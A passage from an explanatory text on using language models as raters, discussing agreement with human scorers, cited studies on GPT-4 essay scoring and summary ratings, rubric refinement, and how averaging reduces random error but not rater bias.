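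The clerks also show why close agreement between people doesn't prove a model wrong when it disagrees with them. A model that read the reports would agree poorly with the clerks' scores. The firm could check by giving the most disputed reports to an outside expert, without revealing which score came from the model. In Casabianca and colleagues' trial, two people's scores correlated at 0.94 on 269 answers from Praxis, a test for teachers, while GPT-4's correlated with the second person's at only 0.53. Unreliable human scores could explain hardly any of that gap.

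On 123 answers from TOEFL, an English test, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the second human rater's at 0.79, while the two human raters' correlated at only 0.70. Casabianca and colleagues warn that this does not show that GPT-4 agreed for the right reasons. The result may also be unstable. On larger sets of answers, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for TOEFL and 0.71 for Praxis, whereas TOEFL had the higher correlation on the smaller sets.

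When people disagree because the rubric is vague, a clearer one may help. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about items that people had already rated, such as short stories, and kept the reasoning that ended in the human score. They used it to write more detailed rubrics, which raised models' agreement with people and with each other. But the model may reach the same score as a person for different reasons, so a firm that tries this should check that the new rubric also helps the model catch planted flaws.

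The ratings of linguistic acceptability in Indian languages are an example of low agreement all round. The human raters shared a view that the models partly missed, but that shared view accounted for little of any one person's rating. If agreement between people is close to zero, as it was among Mohsin's financial experts, the firm can't tell which of the two lower rows applies until it has better human ratings.

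### Individual decisions and group comparisons

A rater that is too unreliable for a decision about one person may still be useful for comparing groups. Suppose a model's scores have a reliability of 0.30. The standard error of one score is then √0.70, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is far too large for a promotion decision. If the firm instead averages 200 reports from each of two offices, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.84 × √(2/200), or about 0.08, so a true difference of 0.3 would be easy to see.

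Averaging does not remove bias:

observed difference = true difference + difference in bias + random error

Averaging more reports reduces only the random error. If the model overrates confident prose, the bias cancels when comparing two offices that write equally confidently, but if one office writes more confidently and gains 0.2 from it, that advantage remains after 200 reports or 20,000. The same applies to a consultant with a confident style.

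To check for such a bias, managers can rate a random sample of reports from each office without seeing the model's scores. The firm then compares how far the model's scores exceed the managers' in each office. If that gap varies between reports with a standard deviation of one point, the firm would need about 400 reports per office to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference in bias between offices. With 100 per office, it would probably miss the difference.

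Developers often compare AI systems in this way. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 15 people's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, including several models and human writers. The raters agreed poorly, with weighted kappas of 0.31 to 0.50. Some weak systems still ranked near the bottom with or without correction for raters' severity and their habit of using only the middle of the scale.

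The correction changed the order at the top. T5 had the highest raw average among the models, but the corrected scores put two models trained on human feedback above both T5 and the human writers. It is unclear which order is right. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a harsh rater lowered every source's scores, and comparisons between sources needed little correction. The researchers also fitted their statistical model separately for each source, which makes the corrected scores harder to compare. The ratings could be used to separate poor systems from good ones, but not to rank the best reliably.

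A language model used as a rater may overrate systems from its own family. Rating more items would then make the wrong ranking look more certain. A developer can reduce this risk by using a rater from an unrelated family and comparing its ratings with human ratings on a sample from each system. The average difference between the two should be about the same for every system.
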